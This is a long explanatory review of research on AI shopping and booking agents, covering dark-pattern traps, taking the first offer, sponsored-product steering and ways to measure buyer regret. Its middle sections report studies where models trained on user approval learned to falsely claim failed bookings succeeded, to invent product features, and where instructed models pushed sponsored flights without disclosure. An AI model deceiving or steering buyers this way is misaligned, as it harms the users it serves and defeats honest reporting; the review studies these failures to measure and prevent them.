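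Stronger models did better in these tests. In the shop with all the steering switched on, and with reasoning set to low, GPT-4o and GPT-5 hardly ever bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and Sol in 51.7%. With high reasoning, Sol reached 90.0%. Liu also found that in two families of open-weight models, larger models generally served the user better.

Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement with Cuvin and colleagues. An agent that stalls counts as having escaped the trap in DECEPTICON but as having failed in CAVEAT, so weak agents look better in DECEPTICON. Scoring can't explain Sol's improvement from 51.7% to 90.0%, though. Even with low reasoning, Sol bought the right product every time on the shop without steering, so the improvement must mostly reflect better resistance to steering.

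That resistance failed when Li and colleagues gave Sol, on its high setting, tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with steering. In every failed run, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements.

### Taking the first offer

An agent can also buy too early when nobody is hiding anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and building contractors. A business could send a proposal listing items and prices, which the customer's agent could accept by paying. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third.

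This is premature commitment, because the agent pays before it has seen offers that could be better. Suppose prices for the same meal are spread evenly between $16 and $24. On average, the first offer costs $20 and the cheapest of three costs $18. Waiting for all three is worthwhile if the user values the extra time and trouble at less than $2. For someone who needs a plumber during a flood, the first acceptable offer may well be the right one.

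The order of the offers mattered more than search ranking, since most of the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the results. Accepting the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. But Bansal and colleagues also found signs that agents made worse decisions when they had more options. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents received more poor proposals early and accepted them.

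If agents behave this way, businesses have less reason to compete on price or quality. Suppose two restaurants sell the same meal for $20, each spends $12 to make it, and one always replies first. Of 100 agents, 90 take the first offer and 10 compare prices, splitting evenly when the prices are equal. The slower restaurant sells five meals and makes $40. If it lowers its price to $18, it wins all 10 agents that compare prices, but makes only $60.

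The faster restaurant sells 95 meals and makes $760. If it raised its price to $25, it would lose the five customers whose agents compare but make $1,170. The slower restaurant would therefore gain far more from replying faster than from lowering its price or improving its food. If all 100 agents compared, the slower restaurant would raise its profit from $400 to $600 with its price cut, and the faster restaurant would lose every sale if it raised its price.

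More recent work suggests that AI shoppers still tend to favour whatever comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias of this kind, and *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a check for it before measuring the model's preferences. An auditor should shuffle the order of the offers between runs. Otherwise, an agent that always takes the first offer could appear price-sensitive because the cheapest offer happened to come first.

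*A Cue's Hidden Price* also proposes reporting such effects as the price premium that a marketing cue can offset. If a "bestseller" badge makes an agent as likely to choose a $22 kettle as an identical $20 one without the badge, the badge is worth $2 to the seller. Expressing the bias in money makes it easier to compare with the other costs of using an agent.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether prominence makes agents commit too early. They moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The agents treated the same product differently because of where it was, so failing to notice the alternatives doesn't fully explain their choices.

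Late information caused similar mistakes. In another test by Li and colleagues, search results showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the product with the misleading price. StubHub's customers faced a comparable problem when fees appeared only at checkout.

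Agents may also buy without asking a question the user told them to ask. In one version of Liu's test, the user's notes say that the user might need a certain feature and that the agent should ask before booking. Agents asked in only 46% of runs, and the model with the best overall results asked in 42%.

In Liu's control version, the notes already contain the answer, so asking the question would waste the user's time. An auditor can compare the two versions to count missed questions and unnecessary ones separately. The models that served users best also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models kept repeating themselves. This suggests that developers can make agents more careful without making them more annoying, at least in a simulation where the user always answers correctly and never gets tired.

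### What instructions and checks can fix

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent. Ersoy and colleagues added warnings to the task in two scenarios. The most effective warning named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, and agents that received it fell for the pattern about 32% less often. They still fell for it in 43.0% of runs, and a user would rarely know in advance which pattern to warn about.

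Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 12% on average. They also tried a guardrail model, a second model that examines each page and tells the agent which elements to avoid. This reduced effectiveness by 28.6%, and the average rate of reaching the right result rose from 23.4% to 58.3%. Guardrails helped most with false urgency and social proof, but they were less effective than the definitions and examples at countering misdirection, such as double negatives and misleading buttons. Some agents recognised a dark pattern but still reasoned that they should do what it was designed to make them do.

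A short instruction from the user can be very effective when it covers the exact situation. In Liu's cancellation test, the site offered a discount or a pause to customers who tried to leave. When the user had ruled out such offers beforehand, no agent accepted an offer in any of the 1,343 runs. Without that instruction, agents accepted 168 times. Nearly all of these acceptances came from three of the 17 models, so many agents evidently don't need the instruction.

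Li and colleagues had more success when they changed how the agent works. Before browsing, their system writes down the user's requirements and keeps them fixed. Before buying, the agent can call a tool that makes it argue, with evidence from the site, that it has searched widely enough and that no missing fact could change its choice. On the general shop, these changes raised Terra's rate of buying the best product from 11.7% to 66.7%. On the tasks with 2,112 products, they raised Sol's rate from zero to 80.0%.

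The extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement. Putting the same advice into the agent's instructions made it run 2.2 times as long, close to the 2.6 times with the full system, but raised Terra's rate only to 30.0%. The tool accounted for most of the improvement on the large catalogue, where the rate reached 66.7% without the written requirements. An agent also needs to be capable enough to use the system. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with it.

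The check more than doubles the running time, which is reasonable when an agent is buying a laptop but probably too slow for a pint of milk. A developer could require it only for subscriptions and for purchases that are expensive or can't be reversed. But every task in CAVEAT has a right product to buy, so these results don't show whether the check would stop an agent from buying when nothing suits the user.

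### Whether completion metrics cause these failures

The experiments show that completion rates can hide serious mistakes. They don't show that training an agent to complete more transactions causes the mistakes, because none of the researchers varied the reward for completing transactions while keeping everything else the same.

Ersoy and colleagues suggest that BrowserUse and Skyvern prioritize getting past obstacles over avoiding deception. An agent trained on completed tasks could well learn this, since clicking "accept" is often the quickest way to continue. But there are other explanations. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents follow instructions too readily, including those in pop-ups, and a model could have picked up that habit without receiving a reward for a sale. An agent may also overlook a pre-ticked box, as people do.

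Guo and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for avoiding manipulation and following the user's intentions as well as for completing tasks, but they didn't train an agent that way. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of a stronger model following their careful buying procedure. With their system in place, the model's rate of buying the best product on tasks not seen in training rose from 4.2% to 22.9%.

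Training can therefore improve an agent's buying decisions, but this experiment included no version trained to complete as many purchases as possible. For a direct test, a developer could train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for every order and the other only for orders that meet the user's request, then run both on the same sites with and without traps. If the first copy made more deceived completions even when both reached the traps equally often, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

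## What training on sales or on-the-spot approval does, and what hindsight ratings change

The closest published experiments to that test train chatbots that advise shoppers. These chatbots don't place orders, so they can't buy too early, but they can persuade a shopper to. Other researchers don't retrain the model but instruct it to favour certain products. Auditors need to distinguish the two because a habit learned in training usually persists when the instructions change. An instruction, such as one to promote a partner airline, works only while it is in the prompt, where an auditor with access can read it. Only the training experiments give direct evidence of what happens when a company uses a metric as a reward.

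### Foresight and hindsight value

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation as soon as it ends. Liang and colleagues compare this with their own method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater first sees how the purchase turned out.

An immediate rating is partly a prediction. Let U be what the purchase turns out to be worth, and E[U] its average over the possible facts about the product. Then

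foresight value = E[U], using the shopper's beliefs after the chat

hindsight value = E[U], using an estimate of the facts that ignores the chat.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the shopper believes. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and there is a 30% chance that a television is suitable. If the chatbot's assurances convince the shopper that the chance is 90%, the shopper buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing and both values are zero. The false assurance therefore scores higher than the honest answer on immediate ratings but lower on hindsight ratings.

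The independent estimate can be imperfect, because the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence it, but it can't be too far off. If the estimated chance were 60%, the hindsight value would be 0.2 and the bad purchase would earn a reward.

The rater also needs to see enough of what follows. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater compares two chatbots after seeing N steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in value is off by at most

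γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in a single step. Take a subscription with monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and monthly results that can differ by $10. The error could be as large as $90 if the rater sees only the first month (N = 0), but no more than about $4 if N is 30.

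### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of rating in a simulated shop. Each customer buys one of three products of the same type, such as televisions, or nothing. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, though some listings leave a feature unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features and sometimes can't see the price.

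They score the result for the customer as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- U = (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price paid) otherwise.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77. With a score of 1 for the best purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one, the buying rule's threshold is 0.5, which is more lenient than the 0.75 in the earlier example. The formula is also lenient about overpaying, since a suitable television at twice the price of the cheapest suitable one still scores 0.5, which is better than buying nothing.

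A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who visits two shops, talks to the chatbot in each, decides what to buy, and then picks the shop that gave the better service. In the hindsight version, it is told whether its purchase met the requirement before it picks. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train the chatbot towards the preferred answers with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO is an online method that scores new answers the chatbot generates during training, while DPO is offline and uses only the fixed set of comparisons. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama-2-7B.

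| Training method | When customers rated | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online | In hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | In hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, and it never scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of these customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued, so the training itself made the advice worse.

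One conversation shows how this happened. The customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. In a clear case of suppressed hesitation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said a $1,010 set was 8K, although the listing didn't give its resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

### What 200 people thought before and after

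Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each one shopping task with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price before buying or leaving. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and everyone rated it again once buyers knew whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility U | Share of buyers who returned the item |
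|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

If a company compared these chatbots by asking customers to rate the chat, it would find no real difference between them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, what customers said at the end of the conversation had no detectable relationship to how well they had done.

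This experiment rewarded the chatbot for approval rather than completed sales. A chatbot could in principle earn a high rating by telling a customer that nothing in the shop was suitable, but a reward per sale would give it nothing for that answer. The experiment therefore shows how training on a satisfaction score can affect a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about training on a completion rate.

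The training feedback also came from a model. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority's preferred shop matched the model's choice for all ten. The model's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. That agreement is good, but the shop was simple and customers had only one requirement.

The purchases were hypothetical too. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, spent none of their own money and could return a television by clicking a button. The 64% is therefore a poor guide to return rates in a real shop. The difference between the groups is more informative because both faced the same conditions, but it comes from ten shopping scenarios with answers the researchers generated in advance, so the evidence is narrower than a reader might expect from 200 participants.

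Hiding the features probably made the false claims more effective. On most shopping sites, a customer can see from the product page that it doesn't mention 8K. That may partly explain why the live experiments on a cross-border platform found no rise in returns. Someone who delegates the whole purchase to an agent is more like the customers in the simulated shop, because they may never open the page.

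The false claims didn't spread far beyond shopping. On one set of tests for made-up answers, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.50. On another test, training on immediate ratings lowered the score more, from 0.57 to 0.50.

### What a buyer can't see in hindsight

Hindsight training can miss upselling when the more expensive product still meets the customer's request. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained in hindsight recommended the $950 one and said it was the only suitable option. The customer later learned that the racks did adjust, so they had no reason to complain.

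Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of *partial* hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought. With what they call oracle hindsight, the customer gets complete information, and ratings match true utility more closely. Complete information is easy to provide in a simulation, but a real buyer who is happy with a $950 dishwasher is unlikely to check the others, so someone would have to show them the cheaper one before asking for a rating.

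Customers who didn't buy anything learned nothing more afterward, so one who left because the chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K would give the same rating in hindsight as on the spot. Hindsight ratings collected this way can detect a bad purchase but will mostly miss a good purchase that the agent prevented.

### A booking assistant that hides its failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user asks for a ticket, and the assistant tries to book it with a tool that returns an error the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give a bad rating.

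The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had received safety training and at first hardly ever misbehaved. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model on the ratings. Within a few rounds, the assistant had learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to put the user off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more deceptive or manipulative in these experiments.

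One of Tannenbaum's cases where good advice and a seller's goals diverge is an agent that invents an action it can't carry out. Here the model learned to invent such actions from ratings alone, without being told to sell anything.

How much this affects a completion rate depends on how the company measures completion. If it takes the agent's word, or infers success from a happy user, training can reward the agent for bookings that were never made. If it counts confirmed orders in the airline's records, a false claim of success isn't rewarded.

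Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but talked more users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Creating doubt to avoid a bad rating is the reverse of pushing for a sale, so an auditor who looks only for excessive confidence would miss it.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed the situation to make honesty unpopular, but real bookings also fail and annoy customers. In the study's therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Nobody has shown this for shopping, but it is a reason to look at the worst cases as well as the average.

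### Training on simulated sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a reward much closer to a conversion rate. They gave a model the description of an electronics product, such as a smartwatch, and asked for a one-paragraph sales pitch that stayed true to it. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated buyers, played by GPT-4o-mini, each had to choose one. The buyers had short biographies, some based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

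One version of the training taught the model to write more like the pitches that most of the buyers preferred. The other also taught it to predict the comments the buyers made while choosing. El and Zou then compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products. They counted how often buyers chose the trained model's pitch, and had GPT-4o flag pitches that might be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. People checked 20 of these labels and agreed with 18.

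The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for a small Llama model, but they come from different versions of the training. Training on choices alone raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. Training that also used comments raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The table below gives all the sales results, including those for a second set of simulated buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town.

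| Simulated buyers | Model | Training on | Gain over an even split of sales (points) | Pitches flagged: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices | +0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices and comments | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices and comments | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Choices | +4.0 | 1.17% → 1.27% |
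| Demographics | Qwen | Choices and comments | +7.8 | 1.17% → 1.24% |
| Demographics | Llama | Choices | +8.8 | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama | Choices and comments | +7.1 | 2.44% → 3.58% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the increases are tiny in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise is about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o labeled each set of pitches three times. In that comparison, it flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so only the first round showed an increase.

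The last row is the clearest case, with about 12 extra flagged pitches, but even that is only around one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets as separate samples. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.91% in one set of results and 1.17% in the other, although the type of buyer can't affect a model that hasn't been trained. That difference is as large as several of the supposed effects of training.

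The sizes of the changes don't fit a simple trade between honesty and sales either. Qwen's largest proportional rise in misrepresentation, 57%, came with almost no extra sales, and its largest sales gain came with almost no extra misrepresentation. Perhaps further training on a model's own writing makes the model slightly less accurate whatever the reward is. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on pitches chosen at random.

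The researchers also tested the sales gain with people. 38 participants compared pairs of descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. So the model had learned something about selling that also worked on humans, though the researchers didn't check whether these people understood the product any better or worse.

The simulated buyers had to buy one of two items, so a pitch won a sale by being more attractive than the other pitch. Because buyers couldn't decline both, the experiment didn't test whether a sales reward leads a model to close sales that shouldn't happen. It also involved no conversation, so the model never had to deal with a buyer's doubts.

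### Models instructed to favour a sponsor

The experiments on instructions used newer models and showed much larger effects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. The user could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

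When a user had already chosen a cheaper airline and asked to book it, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, so an auditor who checks only whether each statement is true would pass them all. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not say it was sponsored in 65% of cases on average.

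In another version, Wu and colleagues told the models the company's commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%. Its size had no consistent effect. Most models responded more to how much money the user had. This fits the earlier point that a fee changes a model's behaviour mainly by influencing the people who build and instruct it.

The models also recommended the expensive flight to users who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer users. A buyer's own agent may reveal which group the buyer belongs to. In *When Agents Shop for You*, a model that read only the conversation between a buyer's agent and a seller's could estimate how much the buyer would pay for headphones. Its average error was $48 on a scale from $50 to $500, even though the buyer's agent had no budget figure.

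Since these effects come from an instruction, another instruction can sometimes remove them. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, ten of them not in the original study. The ten new models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of runs, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. The flights differed mainly in price, which a table makes obvious, so asking for a table may work less well when the drawback is a cancellation rule or a missing feature.

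Telling a model to serve the customer is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to consider only the customer's interests, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to, often recommending it in over 90% of cases.

Maier and colleagues also found that small technical choices can ruin this kind of test. In their first attempt, the model that classified the replies ran out of space before it could answer, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. Anyone who uses a model to score an agent should read some of the raw conversations.

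### Whether people regret a sponsored choice

A recommendation harms a shopper only if they follow it and would have been better off with something else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book that they would actually receive. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were secretly sponsored, so on average they were as good as the rest.

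Among people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Among those who used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. With a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, it was still 55.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

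Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept it, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to give theirs up. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. In the persuasion groups, this means the number of people keeping their book fell by roughly a seventh.

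This is good evidence that a chatbot can redirect a large share of purchases without causing much regret, at least when the products are cheap and equally good. The result might be quite different for a flight at twice the price. The participants also hadn't read the books yet. Their hindsight came from learning how the chatbot had influenced them, which is different from finding out that a book is dull.

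An assistant may be able to steer people toward a sponsored product through its choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulation in which an assistant tends to ask about features where the sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully, and a second program, which has no information about the sponsorship, picks the product that best matches those answers. The second program can still choose a worse product because the assistant didn't ask about the feature the user cared about most. Counting an agent's questions therefore doesn't show whether they helped the user.

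Some models will also mislead buyers simply because they have profits to pursue. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-4o in charge of simulated sellers who could advertise low-quality goods as high-quality. The sellers did so when customer ratings were the only safeguard, but did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if it proved false. Suppose a good item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. Selling the bad one as good earns $8 instead of $4, but only $3 if the seller then loses a $5 deposit. The model stayed the same, so the change in behaviour came from the rules of the market.

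### Which of the three behaviours has causal evidence

The evidence is best for suppressed hesitation. Two research groups trained models on immediate approval, and both found that the models learned to give users false assurances. Liang and colleagues also found that when they changed only the timing of the feedback, the chatbot's customers returned far fewer purchases. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding on-the-spot approval can cause the problem. We can infer little from it about how often that happens in products people use, because the models were small, the training feedback was simulated and the researchers chose situations where the user couldn't check the facts. The evidence that rewarding sales can cause the problem is weak. It consists of the small increases in misleading pitches that El and Zou found, which might have other causes.

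There is strong evidence that an instruction can cause models to upsell. Many models recommended a much more expensive flight after a mild suggestion from the company, and a second team got similar results with mostly different models. None of the training experiments measured whether rewarding sales teaches a model to sell more expensive items or add-ons. In El and Zou's experiment, buyers chose between descriptions of the same product, so the models had no more expensive option to sell.

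There is no causal evidence from training yet that rewarding agents for each order makes them commit prematurely, though the earlier argument that it would is still a good one.

The reward with the strongest experimental evidence against it is a customer rating collected as soon as the agent has finished. This is awkward for a company that wants to stop using completion rates, because such a rating is the obvious replacement.

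## Measuring regret after the purchase

A company has to wait to get a better measure of regret than a rating at the end of the chat. Some signs of regret appear within a minute of the order, and others take months. The longer the company waits, the more the buyer knows about the purchase, but the harder it is to get an answer and to tell whether the agent was at fault.

### Signals in order of delay

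| Signal | Delay | What it catches | What it misses | How a seller or agent could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Minutes | Wrong item, size or quantity | Anything the buyer learns later | Hide the button or delay the confirmation |
| Cancellation | Hours to days | Second thoughts, better offers elsewhere | Goods that ship at once | Ship sooner, or argue with people who try to cancel |
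| Return | Days to weeks | Products that disappoint on arrival | Cheap items and final sales | Charge for returns or shorten the period |
| Complaint or payment dispute | Weeks to months | Misleading descriptions, unexpected charges | People who don't check their statements | Make complaining harder, or contest more disputes |
| Unused subscription | Months | Renewals the user has forgotten | Services people use but no longer think worth the price | Count an opened email as use |
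| Delayed survey | Weeks to months | Regret that led to no action | Losses the user doesn't know about | Survey only loyal customers |
| Repeat purchase | Months to years | Customers who left | Things people buy once a decade | Make leaving difficult, or reorder by default |

Undo is the quickest signal of regret, but it is ambiguous. If users know they can reverse an order within ten minutes, they may approve orders with less thought and reverse more of them, without being any less happy with what they keep.

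Returns have the opposite problem, because some shoppers plan them. Total Retail's *The First Job of a Shopping Agent Isn't Just Discovery* cites a survey in which 51% of Gen Z shoppers said they buy several items or sizes intending to send some back. It also recommends replacing return reasons like "didn't fit" with more specific ones, such as a tight waist or a slipping heel. A company can trace these to something the agent should have asked. The advice is sensible, though the article's writer runs a company that sells sizing technology to retailers.

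The *kept-purchase rate* is the share of completed purchases that buyers do not return, cancel or dispute within a set period. It combines the first four signals, except complaints that lead to no dispute. In the running example, buyers regret 30% of agent A's purchases and 10% of agent B's. Suppose they return 30% of the purchases they regret and 5% of the ones they are happy with, for instance because they ordered two sizes. Agent A would then have a return rate of 12.5% and agent B 7.5%. The kept-purchase rate would rank the agents correctly but greatly understate the difference between them.

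Sellers' use of AI can also weaken a signal of regret. On the cross-border platform that Fang and colleagues studied, sellers used to leave unanswered more than half of chargebacks, which are payments that buyers dispute through their bank. The platform then introduced an AI agent to help defend against these disputes, and the defences' success rate rose by 15%. Some of the buyers who lost presumably had no good case, so the change isn't necessarily bad. But buyers can now win fewer disputes even if just as many of them are unhappy. An auditor should therefore count all the disputes that buyers file.

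The buyer's own agent is a less obvious source of distortion. The agent that ordered a jacket may also be the one the user asks to return it. If the developer scores the agent on kept purchases, it could learn to discourage the return, for example by saying that the jacket will soften with wear. An auditor should test how the agent handles return requests as well as what it does before buying.

Repeat purchases are a weak measure of regret. *Modeling regret effects on consumer post‐purchase decisions* presented 125 undergraduates with a purchase scenario and found that regret lowered their satisfaction and increased their intention to switch brands. When an agent chooses the product, it isn't clear which brand a user who regrets the purchase would switch. Someone with a bad television might avoid the manufacturer or the shop but keep using the agent that chose it.

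### Returns and ratings in field experiments

Most company announcements about shopping assistants report only sales. Fang and colleagues also tracked returns for a year after each purchase and the share of rated orders that received four or five stars. The table shows the four workflows with this data. All figures are relative to the control group, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

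| Where the platform added AI | Conversion | Return rate | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | +21.7% | +2.1% (−9.3% to +13.5%) | +4.5% |
| Search | +1.2% | −1.4% (−4.4% to +1.6%) | +0.3% |
| Product descriptions | +1.3% | −3.9% (−6.6% to −1.1%) | −0.4% |
| Marketing messages | +3.0% | −11.4% (−19.1% to −3.7%) | −1.7% |

The results for product descriptions and marketing messages are good evidence that a company can sell more without causing more returns. The chatbot is the closest of the four to a shopping agent, but its result is much less certain because only 3,076 people in that experiment bought anything. If the chatbot changed nothing about the orders people would have placed anyway, the range is consistent with a return rate for the extra orders of about half to 1.8 times the usual rate. None of the changes in reviews is statistically significant at the 5% level.

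A randomised experiment on a livestream shopping platform had a more clearly positive result. An AI assistant that answered viewers' questions raised sales by 3.00% and reduced the return rate by 12.55%. If orders rose in line with sales, total returns fell by about 10%.

In these experiments, sales rose without a detectable rise in returns, but it is less clear whether regret rose. Fang and colleagues point out that returns can understate dissatisfaction when sending something back is a lot of trouble, which seems likely for cross-border orders. They also report that AI translation in customer service raised satisfaction by 5.2%, but the platform asked customers right after the conversation, so their answers are weak evidence of how they felt about any purchase.

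### Scales that researchers use

Returns miss buyers who regret a purchase but keep it, so a company also has to ask buyers whether they regret it. Medical researchers often use the Decision Regret Scale, which *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out. People rate how much they agree with five statements about a decision: it was right, they regret it, they would make the same choice again, it did them a lot of harm, and it was wise. Each answer is scored from 0 (no regret) to 100, and the overall score is the average of the five.

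In *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (2022), Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues tested the scale on everyday decisions with 2,534 Italian students and found that it still worked well. The scale has no standard cut-off. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as regret and a score above 25 as important regret.

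Those cut-offs are too low for shopping. A buyer might mildly agree that a purchase was right and wise, mildly disagree that they regret it or that it did harm, and be unsure whether they would buy it again. That buyer would score 30, which counts as important regret even though the product may be perfectly acceptable.

The wording of the questions also matters. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 136 patients had an average score of about 15 for whether they would make the same choice again and about 7 for whether they regretted the choice. People may be reluctant to say they regret something, or they may have had other reasons not to repeat the treatment. Either way, a company shouldn't switch between the two questions when comparing agents.

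Another scale, Post-Purchase Consumer Regret, separates regret about the product from regret about how the person chose it. Its statements about choosing cover both thinking too little and thinking too much. Broilo, Silva and colleagues tested a Portuguese version on online purchases by Brazilian students in *Arrependimento do Consumidor em Compras Online* (2016). Regret about better alternatives correlated at 0.90 with regret about thinking too little, but hardly at all (−0.03) with regret about thinking too much.

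Measuring different kinds of regret separately is useful for judging agents, because users of an agent that buys too early should answer differently from users of one that asks too many questions. A single regret score would mix the two problems. But of 315 students, only 68 disagreed with every statement on the scale, so a company that counted any other response as regret would conclude that more than three-quarters of them regretted their purchase.

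### Why people misreport regret

*A Generalized Utility Model of Disappointment and Regret Effects on Post-Choice Valuation* distinguishes disappointment, which arises when a product does worse than expected, from regret, which arises when a rejected product would have done better. A buyer whose television has a dull picture is disappointed, but may not regret the purchase unless they learn that a better one cost the same.

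People may also come to like something more because they chose it. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* describes a 1956 study by the psychologist Jack Brehm in which people chose between two options they found similarly attractive, then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one's actions.

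Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why many experiments of this type are unreliable. Someone who gives two kettles the same rating and then picks the blue one probably liked it slightly more all along, so a higher rating afterwards may only correct the first rating. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies that avoid this problem and still found that choosing changes preferences. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large pre-registered experiment on risky choices, found no such effect.

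It isn't obvious how this applies when an agent makes the choice. A user who didn't choose the kettle has less to justify and might judge it more harshly. But people can also defend choices they never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam, researchers secretly swapped it, and the people then justified the jam they hadn't chosen. Users might do the same when an agent orders the wrong thing.

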